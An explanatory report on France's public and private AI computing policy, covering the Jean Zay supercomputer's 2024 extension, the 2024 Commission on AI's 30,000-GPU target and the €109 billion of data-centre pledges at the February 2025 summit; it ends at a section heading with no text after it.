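# GENCI and Jean Zay in France's sovereign AI policy, from 2023 to the 2025 AI Action Summit

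## How France pays for, runs and shares Jean Zay, and why it was enlarged

Jean Zay is a public supercomputer in Orsay, near Paris. Researchers in France have used it for free since 2019, for scientific simulation and increasingly for artificial intelligence. President Emmanuel Macron promised in June 2023 to enlarge it as part of a policy of "sovereign" AI, and the larger machine opened to all its users in October 2024. Since then, French policy on computing power has followed a public route, in which the state buys a machine that a research organisation runs and scientists share, and a private one, in which investors build data centres and rent out the capacity. The private route became more prominent at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

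### Compute, and who provides it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, using a very large body of text or images. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both repeat simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, which suits a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Jean Zay has three generations of GPU from the American company Nvidia: the V100, the A100 and, since 2024, the H100.

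Engineers rate a supercomputer in petaflop/s, or millions of billions of calculations per second. The rating depends on precision, meaning how many digits the machine uses for each number. A simulation of the climate or of an aircraft engine usually needs 64-bit numbers ("double precision"). AI training can use much shorter numbers, which a GPU processes far faster, so the same machine has several ratings. The headline figures for Jean Zay are 64-bit peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

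Different bodies fund, own and operate Jean Zay. The state supplies most of the money, and GENCI (Grand équipement national de calcul intensif), a public body founded in 2007, buys the machines. According to CNRS, the national research organisation, GENCI's shareholders are the state (49%), the atomic energy commission CEA (20%), CNRS itself (20%), the universities (10%) and the computer science institute Inria (1%). CNRS hosts and operates Jean Zay through its computing centre, IDRIS. GENCI also equips two other national centres, the CEA's TGCC and the universities' CINES. GENCI (2025) put the budget of the national centres at €23 million a year, which helps explain why a large extension needed a special grant.

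"Sovereign" is a looser word, which can mean that a machine is on French soil, that a public body owns it, that French law governs it and its operator, or that it contains no foreign chips. Jean Zay is in Orsay, belongs to GENCI and operates under French law, but its GPUs come from Nvidia and its ordinary processors from Intel, both American companies. Eviden, the French firm that built the latest extension, designed and assembled the racks around those chips. CNRS called the extension a step towards sovereign AI, which is accurate as far as location, ownership and law are concerned. An American supplier could block the next extension by refusing to sell chips, but that would not shut down the existing machine.

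### From the VivaTech stage to a working machine

The idea of a national machine for AI goes back to March 2018, when the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani recommended one in a report on AI. IDRIS was already about to renew its equipment. According to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* (2026), talks with AI researchers showed that their hardware needs could converge with those of the simulation community, so GENCI bought one machine, Jean Zay, for both. Its best-known early product was BLOOM, one of the first very large open-source language models, trained on the machine between May 2021 and May 2022.

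After ChatGPT appeared, the government made generative AI a new priority of its national strategy in early 2023. On 14 June, Macron told VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, "We're going to invest like crazy [in A.I.]," as Vanham (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the new French company Mistral AI, had raised the question of sovereignty with him, saying that France and Europe "can't afford to depend too much on our partners" for such a technology. Macron conceded that the United States and China were "moving much faster than we French and Europeans", in the translation published in French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023).

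The widely reported figure was €500 million to "create champions", which leads AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). That money was for university clusters in research and training. The French government's press release two days later, *France 2030* (2023), gave no price for the promise on computing, which eventually cost less than a tenth as much. Training new models often takes hardware that only states and the largest companies can buy, so the government promised a more powerful Jean Zay within months. It also promised support for a French commercial cloud offer and, later, a much larger public machine, now called Alice Recoque. Macron repeated the promise in a speech on 17 November 2023 and added that private investment was also needed, according to a summary by the Embassy of Japan in France, *マクロン大統領によるAI政策に関するスピーチ* (2023).

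France 2030, the state's investment programme, contributed €40 million to the enlargement, and GENCI added €5 million. Philippe Lavocat, then GENCI's chief executive, said that €40 million equalled everything France had so far invested in the machine. GENCI and CNRS ran the purchase as a competitive dialogue, a procedure in which the buyer discusses technical solutions with the bidders before they make final offers. The dialogue ended in mid-February 2024, and in late March GENCI and CNRS announced the winner, Eviden, part of the Atos group.

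IDRIS and Eviden then reinforced the floor, extended the power supply and the warm-water cooling, and installed 14 racks with 364 servers. Each server holds four H100s, for a total of 1,456. The site could not power and cool all this on top of the existing equipment. GENCI's *Annual Report 2024* records that more than half of the CPU partition, the ordinary processors on which many simulation programs depend, had to be removed. The AI extension therefore partly transferred room and power from one group of scientists to another. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, credits the operation with never interrupting the machine. Although the machine as a whole kept running, climate and environmental scientists had to move a large share of their simulations to the other two centres, and a CNRS deputy director called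 the users' concerns legitimate.

In May 2024, GENCI (2024) still expected to start the new partition in early June. A first group of selected projects gained access in July, and everyone else did in October, sixteen months after the speech. The official inauguration followed on 13 May 2025.

### What the extension added, and what it costs to run

| Part of Jean Zay | Number of GPUs | Peak, petaflop/s (64-bit) |
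|---|---|---|
| H100 partition (new) | 1,456 | 99.9 |
| A100 partition | 416 | 8.2 |
| V100 partition | 1,832 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary processors | none | 2.3 |
| Whole machine | 3,704 | 125.9 |

The extension raised Jean Zay's peak performance from 36.85 to 125.9 petaflop/s, a factor of 3.4. The Cour des comptes says it "more than tripled", while CNRS's inauguration announcement, *Jean Zay supercomputer* (2025), and GENCI both describe the increase as fourfold. "Fourfold" is most likely a generous rounding. GENCI counts the new partition as a gain of 100 petaflop/s, and adding that to the old 36.85 gives 3.7 times the original peak, which rounds to four. But that total still includes about 11 petaflop/s of older equipment that is no longer in the machine.

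The more relevant figure for AI is the gain in the reduced or mixed precision that AI work uses, which CNRS put at 13 times. A laboratory training a language model therefore gained much more than the headline figure suggests, while a laboratory whose simulation runs only on ordinary processors lost capacity.

The France 2030 grant paid for the hardware, but CNRS, as host, alone pays the electricity bill each year for as long as the machine runs. The Cour des comptes estimates the enlarged machine's electricity use at 24 gigawatt-hours for 2025, an average draw of about 2.7 megawatts, and the bill is around €3.4 million. The cooling water carries off heat, and 6.5 gigawatt-hours of it a year warm the equivalent of 1,500 homes on the Saclay plateau. Counting this recycled heat, the court found that computing power per unit of electricity had nearly tripled.

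### Who gets time on the machine

A project leader applies through eDARI, a web portal that serves all three national centres. Public laboratories and companies registered in France can apply. Time on the machine is free and granted for a renewable one-year period, on condition that the work is open research and leads to at least one publication. The portal shows the cost of the hours in euros, for information only.

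Applicants choose a procedure according to how much computing time they need. Dynamic access is open all year, takes a few days to obtain and provides up to 50,000 GPU hours, roughly what six GPUs deliver running all year. Doctoral and master's students may use it. For more than that, permanent research staff apply for regular access, which opens twice a year and requires a scientific and technical review by independent experts. When the H100s arrived, GENCI added strategic allocations, which provide hundreds of thousands of hours over two or three months for very large projects that it considers important to national sovereignty. According to its *Annual Report* for 2025, GENCI had tried these allocations on six projects while it was still deciding how to select them. In one, the software company Linagora was to train new French and European language models, successors to its Lucie-7B, an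 open multilingual model that it had also trained on Jean Zay.

Companies can benefit considerably from these rules. LightOn, a listed Paris start-up, used 800,000 H100 hours in 2025 to train a system that it has since built into its commercial platform. That equals the entire H100 partition for about 23 days. The publication rule applies to the research and still allows a firm to sell a product based on it. Firms that serve paying customers must do so on other machines, because that is no longer open research. Requena (2025), in *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale*, gives the example of a start-up working on breast cancer that does its research on GENCI's machines and its commercial inference at Scaleway, a French cloud company.

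It is unclear how much of Jean Zay's computing time goes to business. Across all of GENCI's GPUs in 2025, firms had 12% of the AI projects and 21% of the hours. GENCI reports that their share of the hours consumed on the H100 partition rose to 70%, or about 630,000 hours a year. These figures are inconsistent, because 630,000 hours is only about 5% of the some 12.8 million GPU hours the partition can supply in a year, and LightOn's 800,000 hours alone exceed the total given for all firms. The 70% may refer to a narrower set of allocations. A few companies did receive very large blocks of time on the newest chips, but the figures do not establish that industry uses most of the machine.

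CNRS counted 72 AI projects on Jean Zay in 2019 and more than 1,400 in 2024. For 2025 GENCI reported 1,693, though that total includes Adastra, the supercomputer at CINES. Most projects are small, judging by the 78% of project leaders across all fields who chose dynamic access in 2024. The count therefore reflects how widely French science has taken up AI, but it is a poor guide to how many teams could train a large model.

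### Queues, engineers and ageing chips

The Cour des comptes estimates demand for the extended machine at more than five times what it can supply, and GENCI also reports saturation by a factor of five in 2025. In GENCI's annual report for that year, one of its shareholders puts requests at nearly five times capacity, but the director of IDRIS puts them at two to three times. The chair of the committee that evaluates applications writes in the report that the vast majority of requests were met, though presumably, in many cases, with fewer hours than the applicants wanted.

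These people are probably measuring different things. Requests are also a poor measure of need when the hours are free, because applicants have little reason to ask for less than their project might need. GENCI's AI committee allocated 74 million GPU hours in 2025, and its projects used 36 million. Some of that gap arises because allocations that begin late in the year run into the next. Still, the figure of five times the supply compares hours requested with hours available, and the amount of worthwhile research that went undone must be smaller. Even on the IDRIS director's lower estimate, at least half of the hours requested could not be granted, which fits the view of the government's Commission on AI in March 2024 that public machines would not be enough.

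Funding for support staff has been slower to arrive than funding for hardware. A researcher who knows biology or astronomy may need help to make a program run well across hundreds of GPUs, and CNRS keeps a team of engineers for this. The 2023 plan set aside €10 million to extend and strengthen the team. The Cour des comptes found that by 30 June 2025 the state had committed the full sum but paid out only €1.3 million, compared with €39.6 million of the €40 million for hardware. Some gap is normal, because salaries fall due over several years. But the state first committed money for the engineers in December 2024, a year after it did so for the machine, and the court reports that the delay caused difficulties in managing the staff.

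According to the same accounts, the state had committed €109.2 million to generative AI and computing and paid out €50.2 million, nearly four-fifths of it for the Jean Zay hardware. Excluding the hardware, the share of committed money that had been spent falls from 46% to 15%. France bought the machine through an experienced public purchaser, and carried out this part of the plan faster than the rest.

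Jean Zay will need upgrading again. Its V100s make up half of its GPUs but provide only an eighth of its peak computing power, and its oldest partitions date from 2019. In the foreword to the annual report that GENCI published in June 2026, one of its shareholders called it essential to prepare their replacement and described the budgetary context as highly uncertain.

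## What the 2024 Commission on AI asked for in computing power

In September 2023, the government appointed fifteen outside experts as the Commission on AI, chaired by Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. While GENCI and CNRS were choosing a builder for Jean Zay's extension, the Commission was trying to estimate how much computing power France as a whole would need. It heard from about 600 people and gave Macron its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), in mid-March 2024.

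The Commission's 25 recommendations would cost €27 billion over five years, which the chairs usually rounded down to €5 billion a year. Two weeks later, they defended the plan before OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology. Aghion put the state's AI investment until then at about €3 billion over eight years, according to the transcript, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), so the Commission wanted to multiply the annual rate by about thirteen. In February 2025, the government's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) reported more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018, about half of what the Commission wanted the state to spend every year.

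### Europe's shortage of GPUs, and the case for having them at home

Europe was somewhat behind the United States in public machines, with 143 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers against 161, but it had only 24% of their combined power, against 53%. In private data centres, the European Union had 1,244 sites and the United States 2,109. This count understates the gap in AI because it gives a modest hosting room the same weight as an enormous AI site. The gap was much wider in chip purchases. According to the Commission, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together bought about 400,000 GPUs in 2023, while European players bought a few thousand, a ratio of very roughly a hundred to one. Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 H100s or equivalent chips in 2024. The Commission conceded that the American companies would install some of their chips in Europe, so the ratio is a better measure of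 who owns the chips than of where they are.

The Commission accepted that Europeans could train and run much of their AI on foreign machines, so it did not ask for self-sufficiency, but it gave three reasons for keeping a minimum of capacity at home. First, some uses are too sensitive to send abroad. In 2024 these were mostly military, and armed forces have their own machines, but the Commission expected tax, health care and justice to follow. The second reason was resilience. The Commission compared computing power to electricity, saying that France need not generate all the electricity it consumes but that having to import 80% of it would be dangerous. Third, if demand rose and domestic supply did not, France would pay more and more to foreign providers and its trade balance would suffer.

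The trade argument is the weakest of these. Filling a French data centre with Nvidia chips requires a very large import, and if an American company owns the building, much of the profit leaves as well. France keeps the construction work, the electricity sales and some of the jobs. The case for resilience is stronger, and the Commission supported it with an idea from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. Governments can control AI through its hardware, because chips are physical objects that an authority can find and count, and because a few companies supply them. The American government was already moving in that direction with an executive order of October 2023, which required cloud providers to declare the location and capacity of their largest computing sites. A country that rents its capacity abroad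 depends on how another government uses this kind of control. Having data centres on its own soil would let it exercise some of that control itself, though it would still depend on whoever sells the chips.

The Commission mostly used "sovereign" computing to mean computing located in France or Europe, whoever owned it. It cited Taiwan, which requires data centres for AI to be on the island but lets Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply nearly all the capacity. The Commission's proposed call for tenders was open to suppliers from outside Europe. At the hearing, Bouverot said France should be pragmatic and work out which data had to stay on French servers and which data it would not be economically viable to keep there.

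The Commission wanted public supercomputers to serve research, sensitive uses and start-ups, with free access for those who contributed to open research, as on Jean Zay. Private data centres would handle everything else, including running models for everyday commercial use. The Commission said the state should keep investing in its own machines, but warned that "public supercomputer capacity, which we must support, will not be enough".

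### Where the target of 30,000 GPUs came from

The Commission based its estimate of the private computing capacity France needed on the AI economy it wanted to see by 2026. A few companies would train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. A larger group would refine them for particular fields, and many more would simply use them.

| Type of company | Companies | H100s for each | Total |
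|---|---|---|---|
| Training foundation models | 5 | 1,000 for training, 1,000 for inference | 10,000 |
| Refining specialised models | 50 | 100 for training, 100 for inference | 10,000 |
| Using models | 1,000 | 10 for inference | 10,000 |
| All | 1,055 | | 30,000 |

All the figures in the column are based on one estimate. From what Meta had published about Llama 2, a leading open model of 2023, the Commission calculated that 100 H100s could have trained its three versions in just over four months. It assumed that models from 2024 onwards would need ten times as much computing power, or 1,000 GPUs, and that less demanding companies would need a tenth or a hundredth of that. The three equal blocks of 10,000 suggest that the Commission was looking for an order of magnitude, and it described the figures as short-term projections. It also reached the total of 30,000 by taking 3% of the chips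 Nvidia expected to produce in 2024, to match France's 3% share of world GDP. That share is proportional to the size of France's economy, but it has no connection with what French companies would use.

The 30,000 H100s in the target would draw 21 megawatts, at 700 watts each. They would use 184 gigawatt-hours a year if they ran continuously at full power, or 110 at the Commission's assumed utilisation rate of 60%. The lower figure equals the annual consumption of 50,000 people, or 0.22% of the electricity France exported in 2023. On this basis, the Commission thought France could double or triple the target to serve its neighbours, and suggested 150,000 GPUs for Europe as a whole.

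The 700-watt figure covers only the chip. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts per GPU, so a real installation would need about 38 megawatts before cooling. That would still be a tiny share of French electricity exports. The harder task is delivering that much power to a single site, and a national total does not show whether the local grid can do so.

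Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s are about 5% of the target of 30,000. They would not quite meet the needs of one of the five foundation-model companies, even if every researcher in France gave up their time on the new partition. The Commission expected the planned exascale machine, which it called Jules Verne and which is now named Alice Recoque, to bring public capacity to just over one exaflop/s, compared with a private target of almost two.

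Models released soon afterwards can help test the assumption that 1,000 GPUs would be enough. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million H100 GPU hours, according to the model card Meta published in July 2024. That would take 1,000 GPUs three and a half years running continuously, so Meta used up to 16,000. But in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A cluster of 1,000 would have needed a little under four months, almost exactly the Commission's estimate. Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, attributed DeepSeek's savings to changes in the model's architecture and training methods and to faster connections between GPUs.

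The estimate was therefore reasonable for a very efficient laboratory making one final training run. It allowed little computing power for the experiments and failed runs that come before it, or for a company that wanted to match Meta by the same methods. It also made no allowance for growth, although the target was for 2026. Groupe d'études géopolitiques found that the cost of training was rising by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or nearly sixfold in two years.

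Companies soon made much larger plans. In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced a cloud platform with 18,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025). That is nine times the allowance for a foundation-model company, although Mistral also meant to rent capacity to customers. A year later Macron (2026) said that France had guaranteed three gigawatts for the data centres of the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Commission's 21 megawatts is less than 1% of that.

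### The instruments in Recommendation 14

Recommendation 14 of the report was to make France "a major center of computing power". It combined measures to increase the supply of compute with one to increase demand.

The Commission's measure closest to existing policy was to speed up the French and European exascale supercomputer projects. It also wanted work to begin immediately on a successor to Jules Verne, because such machines take years to plan and build.

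To get results sooner, the Commission proposed a European group purchase of private computing power. AI chips were scarce in early 2024, and a start-up that wanted a few hundred had little bargaining power compared with Meta. By pooling their orders, many such buyers might get better prices and delivery dates than any of them could get alone.

The Commission proposed a call for tenders for new data centres, with a public guarantee of use. A company that builds a data centre risks not finding customers. Under the guarantee, the state would promise that the capacity would be used, presumably by paying for some of it if necessary. This would cost the state very little unless demand was weak, in which case it would cost a great deal. The Commission did not specify how much capacity the state should guarantee, or for how long, so the possible cost is unknown.

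The winning companies would also get help with their sites and electrical connections. Developers have to find land, obtain permits and secure competitively priced electricity, which involves several authorities. The state could provide this help at little cost, and no investor can supply it alone.

To support demand, the Commission proposed a tax credit that would lower the cost of renting computing power for research and development, provided that the computing centre was in France. It said openly that it cared more about attracting data centres than about subsidising computation. The credit would also have made the guarantee safer by sending customers to the same sites. Because the condition concerned only location, a French start-up could presumably have claimed the credit for renting GPUs near Paris from an American company.

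The Commission budgeted €1 billion over five years for all this, less than 4% of its plan's total budget. Jean Zay's extension cost about €31,000 per H100, including the surrounding servers. At that price, the target of 30,000 H100s would have cost about €930 million, leaving almost nothing for the exascale machines, the guarantee or the tax credit. The budget makes sense only if private investors were to pay for most of the hardware.

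The Commission asked for far more for chips. Recommendation 13, on a European semiconductor industry for AI, would cost €7.7 billion, the most of any item in the plan. It addressed the concern that a country with plenty of data centres still has to buy the chips for them. The Commission favoured chips for inference and for AI in everyday devices, where existing designs were less well adapted and a newcomer might have a chance. It did not propose competing with Nvidia's current products, because it thought public money would achieve little there without customers or an alliance with a digital giant. The new chips would take many years to develop, so the money could not help meet the 2026 target.

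### Objections and answers in Parliament

At the hearing, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou pointed out that Nvidia had spent €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023. He asked how France could create an industry with the sums the Commission proposed when Europe made only 6% of the world's semiconductors. Neither chair addressed the comparison. Earlier in the session, Aghion had argued that the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan was not inevitable and that Europe should use public money to aim for the next generations of chips. Sabatou's figure is still a serious objection, since the whole five-year budget the Commission proposed roughly equals one year of Nvidia's research and development spending.

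Senator Arnaud Bazin asked what share of the investment should go to computing power and how the state and private companies would divide the work. Bouverot gave no share but said that researchers and companies needed access to a great deal of computing power. She recalled hearing from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company had needed another supercomputer from Microsoft immediately when ChatGPT took off. She also mentioned pooling capacity, more economical models and perhaps asking the large cloud companies for a contribution to society. Aghion answered the wider question about public and private money by pointing to the French railways, which the state and private companies had both built, and to the Commission's proposed investment fund, in which €3 billion from the state was meant to attract €7 billion from companies.

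Christine Lavarde, the senator who co-chaired the session, had raised the state of the public finances. Aghion replied that €5 billion a year is 0.3% of public spending, which would in any case grow by more than €200 billion in five years. He said the government needed to choose which parts should grow faster, and that AI would help pay off the debt through growth. His claim about the debt depends on growth forecasts that the Commission itself treated as uncertain.

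The chairs' answers were weakest on the environment. Senator Ghislaine Senée asked whether the projections were compatible with limits on energy, water and rare earths. Bouverot regretted that the Commission had not been able to treat the subject better and said little data was available. Aghion suggested that it deserved its own report. The 110 gigawatt-hours in the compute target cover electricity for the chips, so most of Senée's question remains unanswered.

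Nobody at the hearing asked about the members' ties to industry, although two members had an obvious interest in the subject. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral, which would have been among the five companies training foundation models, and Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. The government had appointed all the members in a personal capacity, and the Commission described its recommendations as a majority consensus. The target soon proved modest, so commercial interest did not inflate the numbers, if it influenced them at all. Bias is easier to suspect in the choice of policy measures, because the tax credit and the group purchase would have reduced Mistral's costs.

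### What the state took up in 2024

Macron's most ambitious figure that spring was for Europe. In a speech at the Sorbonne on 25 April, Macron (2024) said that Europeans had 3% of the world's computing capacity and needed at least 20% by 2030 to 2035 to be credible. If the world total only doubled in that time, Europe's capacity would have to grow more than thirteenfold. The Commission's European target of 150,000 GPUs was about 15% of Nvidia's expected production for one year, whereas Macron's 20% was a share of all the computing capacity in service, which is much harder to raise.

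In May 2024, at Choose France, the annual summit for foreign investors at Versailles, Microsoft announced €4 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure, training and support for start-ups. The company planned to bring up to 25,000 latest-generation GPUs to France by the end of 2025, according to DREETS PACA (2024), the state's economic office for Provence. It would also expand its sites in Paris and Marseille and open another near Mulhouse. Amazon pledged €1.2 billion, which Mobile Europe reported was for logistics and cloud infrastructure.

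In a single announcement, the American company Microsoft had promised 25,000 GPUs for its French data centres, more than four-fifths of the Commission's target of 30,000. The two figures are not equivalent, because the Commission had left out the needs of the digital giants. It noted that hosting one or two of their centres could easily double the total. Microsoft runs its own products on the same kind of chips that it rents out, so French companies could get far fewer than 25,000.

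On 21 May Macron gathered AI researchers and business leaders at the Élysée. He named infrastructure as one of five priorities (Davies, 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*) and promised a new investment fund, with a quarter of its money coming from the state. For computing, he spoke of a strategy to attract private companies along the whole chain "from semiconductors to data centres and the cloud" (translated in Brussels Signal, 2024, *Macron pledges to make France the leader in AI*). Neither account mentions him setting a French target for GPUs.

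The next day's press release from the French government put AI's share of France 2030 at nearly €2.5 billion and named the nine university clusters that would receive €360 million. Its list of new measures included a call for projects to strengthen French cloud services, but not the group purchase, the guarantee of use or the tax credit. By July, the competition authority was citing the Commission's call for computing power as a sign that the subject had become a high public priority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024), but the instruments that would have committed public money to private capacity were still proposals.

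The national coordinator for AI described the result in a review of the strategy, ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024). Under supercomputing, he listed public projects that the state had planned before the Commission reported. To secure GPUs in France, he wrote, the state had recruited private investors, among them the French cloud companies Scaleway and OVHcloud, and international groups that had announced €7 billion at Choose France. Microsoft pledged more than half of that sum. The Commission had estimated that Microsoft and two other American companies were taking 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services, and it had wanted to reduce that concentration.

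## The February 2025 summit and the €109 billion of private pledges

By the end of 2024 the government was counting on private investors for most of the GPUs it wanted in France, and in February 2025 it made private investment its main message. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, after earlier summits in Britain and South Korea. The French government announced data centres in the days around the summit.

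On 6 February, Prime Minister François Bayrou chaired an interministerial committee that opened a third phase of the national AI strategy. Most of its computing measures were for investors. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle offered them 35 sites with grid connections from 2027, electricity rebates, faster permits and a team of officials to help with problems. The same day, the United Arab Emirates signed an AI partnership with France and announced €30 to 50 billion for a data-centre campus, which would be the largest in Europe. Le Monde (2025) reported that its location was still unknown.

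Macron gave the total of €109 billion in a television interview on 9 February. He called it "exactly the equivalent for France of what the United States announced with Stargate" and said "it's the same ratio", according to TechCrunch's *Macron unveils $112B AI investment package, France's answer to US' Stargate*. Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States.

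The French pledges were about as large as Stargate per person. At the exchange rate of the day, €109 billion was $112 billion, or 22% of Stargate, and France has about a fifth as many people as the United States. As a share of GDP, the French pledges were more than twice as large. They equalled about 3.7% of France's GDP of roughly €2.9 trillion, while Stargate equalled about 1.7% of the American GDP of roughly $29 trillion.

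However, Macron was comparing all the large projects he could list in France with a single American project, Stargate. *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025) reports that the biggest American cloud companies spent more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024 alone. Stargate also had a four-year timetable, whereas the French pledges had no common deadline.

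### What makes up the €109 billion

*Make France an AI powerhouse* (2025), a summit brochure from the state investment agency Business France, is the best guide to the total and lists the pledges by company. The pledges add up to €109 billion only if every investor spends the maximum amount it mentioned.

| Investor | Maximum, € billion | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati and French consortium | 50 | AI campus of 1 GW |
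| Brookfield (Canada) | 20 | Up to 15 for data centres, 5 for related infrastructure |
| Fluidstack (UK) | 10 | First phase of a supercomputer of up to 1 GW |
| Amazon (US) | 6 | Cloud infrastructure, up to 2031 |
| Digital Realty (US) | 6 | More than 5 for a programme begun in 2020, perhaps 1 more |
| Apollo (US) | 5 | Finance for energy projects |
| Evroc (Sweden) | 4 | 96 MW data centre at Mougins, near Cannes |
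| Prologis (US) | 3.5 | 400 MW project near Paris, for 2030 |
| Iliad (France) | 3 | Data centres, GPUs and AI research |
| Equinix, Sesterce and Telehouse | 1.4 | Data centres |
| Total | 108.9 | |

If the Emirati consortium spent only €30 billion, the total would fall to €89 billion. Some of the other pledges were not new. Stargardter (2025) noted in *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* that Amazon had already pledged €1.2 billion of its sum at Choose France in May 2024. Equinix's €630 million dates from the same event, and Digital Realty's pledge was mostly for buildings it had started years earlier. Without these sums and Apollo's money for energy, about €77 billion remains, most of it for data centres. That is still a very large amount, but it is 30% less than the headline figure.

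The sums also pay for different things. Evroc's €4 billion would cover a site with up to 50,000 GPUs, at about €42 billion per gigawatt. Doan and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of data centre capacity with Nvidia's latest chips costs €40 to 50 billion, so Evroc was evidently including the chips. Prologis, a property company, planned to spend less than €9 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that its tenants would supply the chips. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told deputies in March 2025 that the projects totalled 3 to 4 GW (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz*, 2025). Building that much capacity with the newest chips would cost €120 to 200 billion, so the €109 billion cannot have included chips for every site.

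The €109 billion is best described as overwhelmingly private, though accounts differ on whether any of it was public. Macron and Chappaz both called the investments private. TechCrunch, adding up the pledges before the official list came out, included €10 billion from Bpifrance, the state investment bank. The items in the brochure add up to its total without this money, so it was probably separate. But Bpifrance is also a partner in the Emirati campus, and its share of the cost would be public capital inside the €50 billion.

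### From a pledge to a working data centre

Developers need land close to a substation with enough spare capacity. RTE runs the high-voltage grid, and Enedis runs most of the local networks. *Securing Network Access*, a guide for investors from the law firm Slaughter and May, recommends securing a suitable site very early. The state helped by identifying 35 sites covering 1,200 hectares, of which at least 16 were immediately available. Four sites belonged to EDF, the state-owned electricity company, and lay next to high-voltage equipment. Another twelve would come with land permits already in place. This help mainly saved developers time, because land was a tiny part of the cost of a gigawatt campus. At €10 to €100 per square metre, 100 hectares would cost at most €100 million.

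Permits also take time, because a large data centre may need a change to local planning rules as well as an environmental authorisation, and opponents can then go to court. A recent law on green industry had cut the authorisation procedure from nine months to six in the best case. It had also created a status for "projects of major national interest", which speeds up planning changes and guarantees a fast grid connection, but data centres did not qualify. The government was supporting a bill to include them. The bill would also remove one level of appeal against data-centre projects, which the government expected to save 9 to 18 months. In his summit speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) promised to handle data-centre projects like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, with simpler procedures, a firm timetable and somebody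 in charge.

Doan and colleagues were less optimistic. They wrote that setting up a data centre in France took at least five years and that the bill, which had been in Parliament since April 2024, had still not passed both chambers. In May 2026, the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages still made the special status the first of its 19 proposals in *Plug baby plug* (2026). In March 2026, the Senate had sent the Assemblée nationale a bill with a different purpose, the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'implantation des centres de données* (2026), which would regulate where companies may build data centres.

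Waiting for a grid connection can take longer than getting permits and building the site combined. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France* (Loupia, 2026) reports waits of up to nine years in the most saturated parts of the Paris region. The region's planning agency partly blames phantom projects, which may never go ahead but can take up places in RTE's queue. The state and RTE were considering a fast track for a shortlist of sites, with connections of up to 1 GW by 2028 or 2029. RTE also plans to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served" in early 2027, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*, an energy news site.

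Low-carbon electricity was France's strongest selling point. Macron told investors that there was no need to drill for energy in France: "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". The country had exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and 95% of its generation was low-carbon. A 1 GW campus running at full power all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, so the surplus could supply ten such campuses. EDF was aiming for an average price of about €70 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power, before taxes and network fees. Large data centres that met certain conditions could also get €10.50 per megawatt-hour off their taxes and €5.70 off the network fee. Together, these reductions would be worth up to €142 million a year to a 1 GW campus, public support that is not included in the €109 billion.

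An annual electricity surplus does not guarantee power at every hour. France's surplus could also disappear by 2035 if the country electrifies its transport, buildings and industry as planned, according to *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), a note from the decarbonisation think tank The Shift Project. In the note's high scenario, data centres would use 80 terawatt-hours a year by then, nearly as much as France's net electricity exports in 2024.

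The state had much less to offer on chips and customers. It promised to support French research on new kinds of chips. Bayrou said the state would use its own purchasing to create demand for French AI companies, and Macron urged European companies to buy European. The committee did not take up the Commission on AI's proposed guarantee of use.

### What the same days brought for public computing

The committee said the state would keep investing in public and private computing and would help French cloud companies expand their AI services, but it gave no figure for either. The main public machine in the plans was still Alice Recoque, which Business France described as equivalent to 25,000 H100s. GENCI and Inria were leading France's application for an AI Factory, an EU-backed service that helps companies and researchers use public supercomputers. The application succeeded in March.

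The larger public announcement came from the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI on 11 February, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Of this, €20 billion would go into a fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, roughly four times as many as in each of the AI Factories then being set up. According to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the EU budget would take on some of the risk to attract other investors, and the first money would come from existing EU programmes.

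Chappaz told deputies that €50 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion would be public, including the €20 billion for gigafactories. The other €150 billion depended on private investors, much like the French total. InvestAI had a different purpose, since its gigafactories were meant to give companies of every size access to very large machines.

At the summit, about sixty countries signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

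### Whether €109 billion was enough

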